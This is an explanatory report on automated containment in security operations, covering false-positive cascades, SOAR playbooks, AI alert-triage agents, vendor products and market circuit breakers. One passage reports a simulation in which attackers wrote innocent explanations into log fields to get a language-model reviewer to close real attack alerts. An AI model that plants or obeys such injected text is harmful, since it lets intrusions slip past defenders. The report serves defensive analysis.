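### When one error strikes many machines

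A company can budget for separate mistakes that happen at a steady rate, but one wrong rule that causes the same mistake everywhere at once is much harder to plan for.

Suppose a rule flags 2,000 laptops within a minute. Wrongly isolating them all would leave most of the company unable to work and might cost $10 million. If waiting during a real attack would still cost $50,000 per laptop, or $100 million in all, the threshold rises to 9%. It would stay at 0.4% if wrongly isolating the laptops cost only $200 each, or $400,000 in all.

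The probability of a real attack is also easy to misjudge. Two thousand alerts amount to a single piece of evidence if one faulty rule produced them all, even though they look like a fast-spreading attack. One person can review a single decision to isolate 2,000 laptops, though nobody could review each laptop separately in time. Even that one review would take too long against a worm as fast as SQL Slammer, so a company might let the software isolate the first fifty machines without approval and require approval for the rest.

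In April 2010, a false positive in McAfee's antivirus software disrupted many computers. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*, McAfee released new virus definitions at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April to help the software recognise a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software instead mistook svchost.exe for the virus and quarantined the file, which Windows uses to run many of its basic services. The affected machines then restarted over and over, according to Microsoft (2010).

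DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains why the damage was hard to reverse. Companies used a central McAfee tool to send new definitions to all their computers, which apparently made the faulty file spread faster. The same tool couldn't deliver the correction because the affected computers had lost their network connection. An action that seems reversible may therefore disable the system that staff need to reverse it.

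Early estimates put the number of affected machines at 30,000 to 60,000. McAfee said the error hit 0.5% of its corporate customers (eWEEK, *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*), but those customers included police forces and hospitals. Prince (2010), in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, reports that the Kentucky state police had problems and that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries.

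McAfee's software had no AI agent that could have questioned the faulty definitions. Someone asked to approve the removal of svchost.exe might have recognised the name, though many people would have trusted the virus warning. Testing the new definitions on a few computers first would have been a more reliable safeguard. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused an outage that showed the industry was still vulnerable to this kind of failure.

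### A hospital, an executive and a provoked defence

Shutting down a hospital's prescription server by mistake could delay medicines, but waiting during a real attack could let an intruder encrypt every ward's records. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *L*, so the danger to patients does not by itself favour either choice. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, however severe they are.

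The hospital can change that ratio in advance. Up-to-date printed medication lists would make a shutdown less harmful. Cutting only the server's internet connection may be better still, because the wards could keep using the server while an outside attacker would find it much harder to control. If this costs $20,000 when it is a mistake and prevents $1 million of loss when it isn't, the threshold for acting is only 2%. Hospitals that refuse to put a price on a delayed dose of medicine can forbid automatic shutdowns but still allow automatic disconnection from the internet.

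The second case is a chief financial officer whose account shows a suspicious login. On an ordinary night, a wrongful lockout might cost $500 and waiting during a real attack might cost $500,000, so a lockout is justified if the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. On the last night of merger talks, a wrongful lockout could make the company miss a deadline worth $2 million. Waiting could also cost more that night, perhaps $3 million, because a thief could read the company's final offer. These losses raise the threshold to 40%, so an alert that justified a lockout a week earlier might not justify one now.

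The software has no information about a merger unless someone enters it. A human reviewer may not know about it either, since companies usually tell only a small group, which is unlikely to include the night-shift analyst. An executive's office could attach an instruction to the account, such as "phone before locking", without giving the reason. The software could also end the session and require a physical security key, which would stop most thieves and delay the real executive by a minute.

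The rule fails more seriously when an attacker sets off the defence on purpose. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone with a list of staff usernames can lock out the whole company. If 3,000 lockouts cost $200 each, the attacker can do $600,000 of damage with a simple script. An attacker who can fake the source of hostile traffic might similarly make the software block a supplier.

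In these cases an attack is under way, so *p* is close to 100% and the formula favours acting at once. But the formula holds only if acting prevents the loss, and here the defence causes it. A better detector wouldn't help, so the company needs a response that an outsider can't exploit, such as asking for a second proof of identity after several wrong passwords instead of locking the account. It can also make blocks expire quickly and, once lockouts pass a set number per hour, require a person to review them. Ghanem's scale accounts for this danger because it includes whether an attacker can shape the inputs.

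Attackers can also exploit human review by flooding analysts with alerts to use up their attention. *RADAMS* (2021) addresses these attacks and proposes choosing which alerts to show according to how much an analyst can take in. A company that removes its reviewers avoids this problem, but becomes easier to trick into locking out its own staff.

Attackers can also trick an AI reviewer into dismissing real attacks. In Canale's simulation, the language model dismissed more attacks when attackers wrote innocent explanations into log fields they controlled. The complete system was harder to fool. Over four rounds of attempts, the attacker twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but all seven attacks still reached analysts through other alerts that the attacker couldn't alter.

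### Investigating before acting

Sellers reply that these calculations apply to old detectors that judged one event at a time. Newer products gather evidence before they act, and each independent piece can raise precision sharply, as the second alarm did in the earlier example.

CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* advertises over 98% accuracy for an agent that judges alerts from the company's own products. A footnote defines accuracy as agreement with the analysts of CrowdStrike's managed service. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts were real attacks. In the invented company, with 19 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, a program that dismissed everything would agree with a perfect analyst 98.1% of the time. CrowdStrike's agent surely does better than that, but the advertised figure doesn't show by how much. The company is also more cautious than its slogan about acting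 "at machine speed" suggests, since the agent takes automatic response actions only if the customer sets them up.

Some published tests report the two error rates separately, so readers can estimate precision in other settings. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on small sets of alerts. On one set, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised every attack and dismissed 46 of 50 false alarms. The table shows this result alongside those of two studies from the previous section. Its last column applies each system's error rates to the invented company's 1,019 alerts.

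| System | Attack alerts it flagged | Harmless alerts it flagged | Precision in the test | Precision with 19 true and 1,000 false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 97.1% | 26.6% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 100% | 8% | 93% | 19% |
| AIDA, by Tsegai and colleagues | 96.9% | 1.2% | 95% | 61% |
| Simplest design tested by Tsegai and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.1% | 99% | 92% |

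Precision falls in the last column because attacks made up between 18% and 60% of the alerts in the tests but only 1.9% in the invented company. The last column is only a rough guide. *SIR-Bench* built its false alarms to look suspicious, so a real queue would probably contain easier ones, while AIDA's test was unusually easy. *SIR-Bench* also found large differences between types of alert. The agent wrongly accepted just over half of the false alarms about malicious files, the kind that might lead software to isolate a laptop.

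The simplest design had the best precision, although it missed 40% of attacks. It would be a terrible replacement for analysts, but it might work well as a trigger for automatic action, handling the clearest cases alone and leaving the rest to people. Its measured precision depends on a single false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts, though, so a second would have lowered it noticeably.

All these models date from 2025. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but proving that would take larger tests. GPT-5 made no errors on 30 harmless alerts in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, but a model that errs on 10% of such alerts would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score. To reach 99% precision in the invented company, a system could accept only about one in 5,000 false alerts as real. Showing with reasonable confidence that it stays within that limit would take a test of more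 than 15,000 harmless alerts without an error.

Few actions need 99%, however. Even 6% precision is well above the laptop's threshold of 0.4%, and AIDA's 61% would justify stopping the database if it held up in practice. These figures are averages over many alerts, but the rule requires a probability for the particular alert. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Canale's specially trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, right or wrong. A seller that requires high confidence before its software takes any containment action, as Microsoft does, should be able to show how often actions at that confidence level are correct.

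Canale also simulated the choice between acting and waiting. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, with a median time of 8.9 minutes. Having a human review every alert stopped 32 attacks, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and analysts did 76 reviews a day instead of 6. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two hit harmless activity, a precision of 87.5%. The simulated company had 200 employees and suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the false alarms stayed the same, precision would fall to about 7%. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a wrong action can affect few systems or people.

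Buyers can measure precision on their own networks by having the software record what it would have done while people still make the decisions. In a few months, a large company might collect hundreds of proposals to isolate laptops. The software might propose stopping a production database only twice a year, so the company would have the least evidence about the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

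## Playbooks and automatic containment

Companies were deciding whether to let software act alone long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s, many installed intrusion prevention systems, which compare passing network traffic with known attacks. These systems can either drop traffic that looks like an attack (blocking mode) or let it through and raise an alert (detection-only mode). Companies often left them in detection-only mode because a false positive in blocking mode could cut off a customer or stop two offices from exchanging data.

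The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) reports that companies had let antivirus products remove files automatically for nearly two decades, without knowing how the products reached their decisions. Yet many of these companies wanted staff to review the same actions when their own automation proposed them. McAfee's faulty update in 2010 showed that a vendor's automation could also go badly wrong.

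The laboratory recommended judging each action by its benefit and its "regret", meaning the disruption it might cause. An action with low regret can be worth automating even when nobody has confirmed the threat, such as blocking a suspicious internet address that nobody in the company has ever tried to reach. This applies the action threshold from the previous section without the numbers. If the threat is unconfirmed and the action could disrupt the business, the laboratory advised investigating first.

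### How a phishing playbook runs

SOAR software tried to automate a whole response instead of a single block. *The future of SOAR* (Chesla, 2020) dates the first products to around 2014. Gartner coined the name later. D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?* (2024) dates this to shortly after D3 demonstrated its product at a 2016 conference, though D3 has an interest in being remembered as a pioneer. Gartner's *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions* (Lawson and Shoard, 2023) describes SOAR as a merger of three older kinds of product: one that tracked incidents, one that ran scripts across several tools, and one that collected information about known threats.

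SOAR software works through playbooks, which are scripted sequences of steps for handling one kind of alert. Suppose the payroll clerk's password was stolen through an email with a link to a fake login page, and a colleague who received the same email reports it. A simple phishing playbook might run like this:

1. The software opens a case and copies the email into it.
2. It extracts the sender's address, the links and any attachments.
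3. It looks these up in lists of known threats and opens the link on an isolated test machine.
4. If it finds nothing suspicious, it closes the case and thanks the colleague. Otherwise, it searches for other copies of the email and for anyone who opened the link.
5. It sends an analyst the evidence and a proposed response, such as deleting the email from 40 mailboxes, blocking the fake page and resetting the clerk's password. Then it waits.
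6. Once the analyst approves, it sends the commands to the mail system, the firewall and the login system.
7. It records what it did and closes the case.

Only the fifth step needs a person, and whoever writes the playbook can delete that step or split it so that the software deletes the emails at once but waits for approval before resetting a password. A SOAR product from ten years ago could therefore run with no human in the loop, just as an AI agent can today.

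### What companies automated

Most companies automated part of the process. *The State of SOAR Report, 2020* (2020), a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells SOAR software, found that 53% of respondents handled incidents with a mix of manual and automated playbooks, while 18% used automated ones. Half had automated collecting data from multiple sources, and 46% had automated ranking alerts. Later steps relied more on people, with 38% using mostly manual processes for investigation and 35% for response.

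In SANS's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), phishing response was the most commonly automated process, at 52% of organisations, ahead of vulnerability management at 43% and data enrichment (adding background information to an alert) at 42%. Automating the response to a full breach was still mostly a goal. These figures don't show how many organisations had removed the approval step, since a phishing playbook that waits for an analyst's approval could still count as automated.

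None of these surveys reports separately on disabling accounts or isolating servers. The closest evidence is *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which sorts companies by the riskiest actions they let AI take alone. The survey is by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

| What the company lets AI do | Share |
|---|---|
| Sort alerts, with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person then carries out | 44% |
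| Carry out low-risk actions alone | 30% |
| Carry out medium-risk actions alone as well | 13% |
| Act with full, unsupervised autonomy | 0% |

AI took no action alone in 57% of cases. Companies that treat isolating a server as high-risk would still leave it to people, and many probably do the same with executives' accounts. Only 40% of the survey's 250 respondents already used AI in their SOC, so the table may describe only about 100 organisations.

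Full automation doesn't seem to be spreading quickly. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 13% of respondents had fully integrated automated response into their operations, down from 16% a year earlier. Lemon suggests that companies were worried about false positives and the effect on the business, but with roughly 300 respondents the decline could also be chance. The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than the change between years. In the *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024), 16% of respondents reported fully integrated automated response, but only 8% chose "fully automated response systems" when asked how their organisations responded to threats.

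Fear of disruption is one reason for the caution. GlobeNewswire's *Cyber Security Teams Harness Automation and AI to Drive Productivity Gains* (2025) reports a survey of 750 senior security professionals in which 23% named breaking systems as a key challenge of automation. But other technology problems were more common, and the history of SOAR suggests that many companies struggled to get their playbooks working at all.

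### Why many playbooks disappointed

Playbooks need constant upkeep. In the 2024 SANS survey, about 68% of respondents named the engineering effort of building and maintaining automation as one of the hardest things about SOAR, compared with 48% who named software costs. Chesla points out that small teams need automated triage most but can't maintain the software that does it.

Part of the work is keeping the tools connected. A playbook disables the clerk's account by sending the login system a command in a particular format. If the login system's maker changes the format, the command may stop working. D3 Security says teams often discovered such failures during an incident. These failures are especially dangerous without an approval step, because nobody may be watching when the lockout fails, and the company may believe the thief no longer has access.

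Playbooks also cover only the cases someone expected. A script for stolen email passwords might not help if the thief uses one to enter a separate payroll system. Another playbook could cover that case, but someone would have to write and maintain it. D3 says most playbook libraries stopped growing at a few dozen scenarios. D3 now sells a replacement for such libraries, but Lawson and Shoard also found that buyers used SOAR for relatively few purposes.

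Many companies didn't have a clear process to automate. If two analysts handle the same alert differently, someone has to decide which is right before writing the script. Schmidt (2024) found in *SOAR* that automating an entire workflow was more likely to fail than automating single tasks, and that most organisations weren't running a dedicated automation tool. Lawson and Shoard warned against treating automation as a way to avoid hiring, and noted that it can "break lots of things, very quickly".

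### Gartner's verdict and how sellers use it

In 2024, Gartner rated SOAR "obsolete before plateau" in its Hype Cycle for Security Operations, a yearly chart of how expectations for technologies rise and fall. The rating means Gartner expected something else to replace SOAR before it reached mature, widespread use. According to D3 Security, Gartner also lowered SOAR's benefit rating from high to moderate.

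Gartner's verdict was on SOAR as a separate product, and automated response itself survived. In 2023, Lawson and Shoard had already described other security tools taking over SOAR's most popular functions, such as sorting reported phishing emails. Google bought the SOAR company Siemplify in 2022 and has since made its product part of a larger security platform. Managed detection services also came to rely on SOAR internally, so their customers could benefit from playbooks without writing any.

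Sellers of AI agents treat SOAR's shortcomings as a reason to buy their products. Wu (2024), in *Gartner Says SOAR Is Out*, used Gartner's verdict to promote AI analysts from Dropzone AI. Swimlane's *What is an Autonomous SOC?* calls SOAR "brittle" and contrasts it with AI that can change its plan during an investigation. Torq's *Gartner Says “SOAR Is Obsolete” in ITSM Hype Cycle* offers to "emancipate" companies from SOAR. Yet Lawson and Shoard had listed both Swimlane and Torq as SOAR vendors the year before the verdict. Torq also quotes Gartner's praise for "one-click remediation", which is weak support for removing people, since a person presumably still has to start the remediation.

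The sellers are right that an agent can handle some cases nobody scripted. When the thief moves from email to the payroll system, an agent with access to both could follow without waiting for a new playbook. It might also repair its own connections. D3 says its software typically does this in 18 minutes and that the industry norm is four to six weeks.

But SOAR disappointed companies mainly because of the engineering it required, its cost and their own unclear processes. Analyst approval was not the main problem, so this history supports replacing the script more than removing the reviewer. Agents also need integration and upkeep. Kohgadai reports that 46% of the teams that tried to build their own AI tools for the SOC had abandoned or replaced them, or never got them into use. Prophet Security sells an alternative to such tools, but SANS (2026) found a similar gap. It reports that 79% of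 SOCs use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have integrated it into a defined workflow.

Agents can be slower than scripts. Crawford and Ehr (2025), analysts at 451 Research, explain that people decide in advance what a script will do, so it can run immediately when an attack happens. An agent decides during the attack, which can take minutes. For a familiar attack, a script that locks the clerk's account may therefore be faster and easier to predict.

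### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption in 2022, according to Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR’s automatic attack disruption*. Microsoft writes and maintains the detection and response logic, so customers avoid much of the work that made playbooks disappointing. They also have less control over what triggers an action.

The feature first combines signals from laptops, email, user accounts and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls and acts against them. Microsoft contrasts this with ordinary blocking, which can rely on a single sign of an attack.

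Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions, based on data from real customers. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, meaning the share of detections that are correct, rather than a score that a model assigns to its own output. Microsoft first runs each detector in audit mode, which records detections without acting on them, and then releases it gradually.

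Even at 99% precision, a company with ten containments a year would expect one wrongful action per decade, and 50,000 such companies would together expect 5,000 a year. Errors can also be concentrated in one type of action. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong and all 10 are among 20 lockouts of travelling executives, half of those lockouts are mistakes, though overall precision is still 99%. Microsoft doesn't give the numbers of actions and errors behind its precision figure, and its own software and experts help decide which detections were correct.

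The figure also doesn't show how many attacks the feature misses. A company that dismissed its night shift because of the 99% would still need someone to handle those attacks.

Four of the actions it can take differ in how much they disrupt and how they end.

| Action | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious machine | Staff release the machine |
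| Isolate device (in preview) | Blocks most of a machine's network traffic but keeps its link to security services | It expires, or staff release the machine earlier |
| Contain user | Stops an account from reaching protected machines without disabling the account itself | The restriction is temporary |
| Disable user | Suspends the account | Staff re-enable the account |

The mildest action isn't always enough. Containing the clerk's account would keep the thief off protected laptops and servers, but a thief reading the clerk's email through a web browser could probably continue, because the account would still work elsewhere. Disabling the account would stop this, but it would also lock the clerk out completely if the login was genuine.

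Customers can exempt particular accounts, groups of machines and internet addresses from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection. To turn the whole feature off, a customer has to open a support case and explain the decision.

The "Semi" automation setting could easily mislead a cautious buyer. Its strictest version requires approval for all remediation actions on a group of machines. But Microsoft explains elsewhere that machines on this setting remain subject to attack disruption, so the software could cut off a server without manual approval. To exempt the machines, a company must choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation.

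Microsoft lets staff undo an action in a few clicks once they have dealt with the threat. It also warns that other automation might reverse a lockout by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, and it could reopen the clerk's account while the thief is still trying to use it.

### Blackpoint's identity agent

Blackpoint Cyber sells a narrower kind of automatic containment. It runs a managed detection service for managed service providers, companies that look after other businesses' computers. In July 2026, it released an AI agent that protects only Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the agent looks for patterns such as suspicious logins and inbox rules, so it should detect the payroll clerk's case. If its confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, ends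 open sessions, forces a new password and records its reasoning. If not, it passes the case and its reasoning to a human analyst.

Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports an average containment time of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds. The average would be shorter than the invented ten-minute response with human approval, but Blackpoint doesn't say when it starts timing. If it starts at the alert rather than at the thief's login, slow detection could still give the thief a long time to act.

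Unlike Microsoft, Blackpoint gives no figure for the confidence it requires. It says the agent worked alongside its analysts, without acting alone, until the agent's recommendations consistently matched the analysts' validated judgement. This is a sensible trial, but it can't reveal mistakes that the agent and the analysts share. If both tend to mistake logins from hotels for account theft, the agent will pass the trial and then lock out travelling employees.

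Blackpoint is also careless about its evidence. Its blog post says it trained the agent on data from "millions" of protected accounts and "thousands" of breaches, but its press release of the same day gives nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. A buyer should ask for the agent's error rate and how Blackpoint measured it, though the difference doesn't show that the agent works badly.

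Blackpoint's narrow scope makes these gaps easier to accept. The agent can lock an employee out, but as described, it doesn't shut down servers or delete files. Microsoft covers more kinds of attack and can act on machines as well as accounts, so it could also make more kinds of mistakes.

### Limits on unattended action

Letting software act without approval is easier to accept if it can't do much harm before someone notices a mistake. Five limits help reduce that harm, but an attacker who knows about them can exploit each one to some extent.

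The first is reversibility. Staff can reopen a locked account in a moment, but they can't restore a wiped disk without a backup. A company should test the reversal under realistic conditions, since McAfee's faulty update cut off the network connection that its repair tool needed. Even a perfect reversal can't make up for a deadline missed during the lockout. An attacker can also exploit an easy reversal by phoning the help desk, posing as the clerk and claiming that the lockout was a mistake. Staff who have seen many false alarms may believe the story, so they should check the caller's identity through a separate channel and review the evidence before reopening the account.

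A small blast radius, meaning that one wrong action can affect only a few systems or people, also limits the harm. Disabling the clerk's account mostly affects the clerk, but disabling an account that the payroll program uses could delay everyone's wages. An attacker who wants disruption may try to provoke that lockout. Even when each action is small, a faulty detector in a seller's software can trigger many of them at many customers at once. Microsoft's gradual release of new detectors reduces this risk, and buyers should expect something similar from any seller whose product acts alone.

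Automatic expiry ends a restriction even if everybody forgets about it. This works well for a blocked internet address but is risky for a stolen account, because the attacker can wait for the lock to expire. If the software locks the clerk's account for four hours at 3:11 a.m., the account will reopen at 7:11, before the first analyst arrives at 8:30. Weekends are worse, because no analyst is at work for the 62.5 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8:30 a.m. on Monday. The lock on a stolen account should therefore last until the user passes a check, such as setting a new password and giving a second proof of identity, or at least until someone has looked at the case.

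Exclusion lists keep the software from shutting down important systems by mistake, but those systems are often the most valuable to an attacker. Someone who breaks into an exempt executive's account avoids the automatic response. An excluded range of IP addresses can shield any machine inside it in the same way. A company can have the software phone someone or take a milder action instead of exempting these systems completely. It should also keep the list short and private.

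The last limit is a cap on actions per hour. With a cap of 20 lockouts an hour, a faulty rule that would have locked 3,000 accounts can lock only 20 before a person has to review the lockouts. At the invented cost of $200 per lockout, that reduces the damage in the first hour from $600,000 to $4,000. Microsoft doesn't mention such a cap in its overview of attack disruption.

Caps are also easy for attackers to abuse. An attacker with a list of usernames could provoke 20 lockouts of unimportant accounts, then use the payroll clerk's stolen password while the software waits for approval. The company can count lockouts separately for each detection rule, so that those triggered by failed passwords don't count toward the cap for those triggered by forwarding rules. It can also reserve some lockouts for its most sensitive accounts. Reaching the cap should alert someone, even at night, because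 a sudden run of lockouts means either the software is malfunctioning or someone is attacking the company.

An automatic response is also harder to call low-regret when an attacker can trigger it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory gave locking accounts after repeated failed logins as an example of an action with high benefit and low regret, which is reasonable only if nobody triggers the lockouts on purpose.

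All five limits depend on who can change them. In Microsoft's product, a Security Administrator can add an account to the exclusion list, so a thief with an administrator's password could exclude the clerk's account from the automatic response before using it. Ghanem's rule that only people may change the limits doesn't prevent this, because the thief is logged in as an authorised person. If a second administrator had to confirm each change, one stolen password wouldn't be enough.

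## Trading halts and security outages

Stock and futures exchanges have decades of experience with software that acts faster than people can follow. They limit this software with circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when it crosses a set threshold so that people can review it before it resumes. A cap on how many lockouts a security product can impose per hour is also a circuit breaker. Regulators have investigated the worst market failures almost second by second, so there is better evidence about automatic stops in trading than in cybersecurity.

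### The selling spiral of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered to close 348 points down. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their findings.

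The trouble began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm that was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale of this kind, which it made partly by hand.

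The volume rule made the algorithm sell faster when trading volume rose, even if there were no new buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute and the algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 100,000, the algorithm sells 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy. Something similar happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts the algorithm sold and then resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

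By 2:45:27 the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. A second later, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, said the trigger was a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second. The E-Mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose more than 40 points, almost 4%, in the next three minutes.

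An automatic stop can work without anyone knowing what went wrong. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but selling pressure eased and buyers came back, probably because the pause interrupted a chain in which each program was reacting to the previous one's trades. It didn't fix the selling algorithm, which kept running until about 2:51 while prices rose.

One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, since prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers without it. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar brief pauses in every market, but as the exchange's owner it had a reason to praise its own software. The regulators had less at stake, and they also called the pause an effective way to give traders and algorithms time to adjust.

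In a survey a month after the crash, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed it mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded much as they had on the previous three days, trading many contracts while holding few. Both views could be partly right, because fast traders' software could accelerate a fall that someone else had started, even while working exactly as its owners intended.

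### When everyone stops separately

Automatic pauses partly caused the crash in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused at nearly the same time. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some traded by hand, but trading volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only a few of their usual shares.

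Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled all of them that evening.

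A company could make the same mistake with its defences. Suppose its email filter, laptop protection and login checks each hand control to staff after an unusual number of alerts. A large attack might trigger all three handovers at once and leave one night analyst to do the work of three products. The company should decide in advance which products will keep running automatically.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

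In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares, starting with those in the S&P 500. If a share's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the US for five minutes. Some absurd trades still went through before a halt, so the exchanges later replaced the circuit breaker with price bands, also called "limit up–limit down".

A price band follows each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band normally extends 5% above and below that average for most large companies, and 10% for most smaller ones. Exchanges refuse trades outside it. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. An ordinary price jump therefore doesn't stop trading if buyers or sellers return within those 15 seconds.

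The table sets these rules beside the market-wide halts and the overnight rules for stock index futures, which CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes.

| Rule | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Band for a single share | Usually 5% or 10% from the recent average | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause after 15 seconds at its edge |
| Market-wide halt, first and second levels | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% from the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, except late in the day |
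| Market-wide halt, third level | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Overnight futures pause | Price moves 3.5% within an hour | A two-minute pause |
| Overnight futures limit | Price moves 7% | Trading continues, but not beyond the limit |

The last row is less drastic than a halt. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that the market stays open at the limit, so people can still trade at prices within it. The equivalent in a SOC would be software that is allowed to keep taking mild actions after it has used up its quota of severe ones.

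US shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, according to a later count by SEC staff. Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They couldn't do this confidently when some of the shares had no current price or trading in the fund kept pausing. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The bands stopped trades at wild prices, but so many separate pauses also made it harder to find the right price. The market-wide halt didn't take effect because the S&P 500 fell by less than 7%.

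In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index fell to the 7% limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes and resumed as planned, and the index never fell as far as the 13% limit. But on the first three of those days, it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Investors were selling because of bad news, which a 15-minute pause couldn't change. In 2010 the worst of the fall came from programs reacting to one another, so even a five-second pause may have helped.

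Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market of optimistic and pessimistic investors. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, but they could not adjust their holdings during a halt, so they have to cut their borrowing before it begins. More of them sell as the price approaches the limit. In the model, this selling lowers the price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the limit. Economists call this pull toward the limit the magnet effect.

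China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rules paused share trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after 7%. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rules. Prices might have fallen anyway. China's limits were also much closer together than the American ones, which gave investors more reason to rush to sell after the first pause. The model leaves out faulty software like the algorithm of 2010, whose owner didn't want to sell at just any price, so it doesn't show that markets would be better off without halts.

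An intruder could behave like the investors in the model. A ransomware gang might prefer to spend days copying files before encrypting anything. But if software isolates the first machine the gang uses, the gang may expect to lose the others soon and start encrypting at once. This is another reason for containment to cover every machine and account the attacker controls.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

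Exchange rules leave each firm to control its own software. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, ran out of control for 45 minutes. The fullest account is in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the full order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades and didn't test Power Peg again. If anyone turned it on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

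In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with large unwanted holdings and lost over $460 million.

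From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. The company had nearly an hour and a half to prevent the loss, so human speed wasn't the problem at this stage. As at Hugging Face, there was a warning, but it didn't reach anyone as urgent.

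Speed mattered after the market opened. Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but their monitoring tool couldn't stop orders. It also raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and showed outdated figures when trading was heavy. In the terms used for security products, Knight had people on the loop, but they were poorly placed to intervene.

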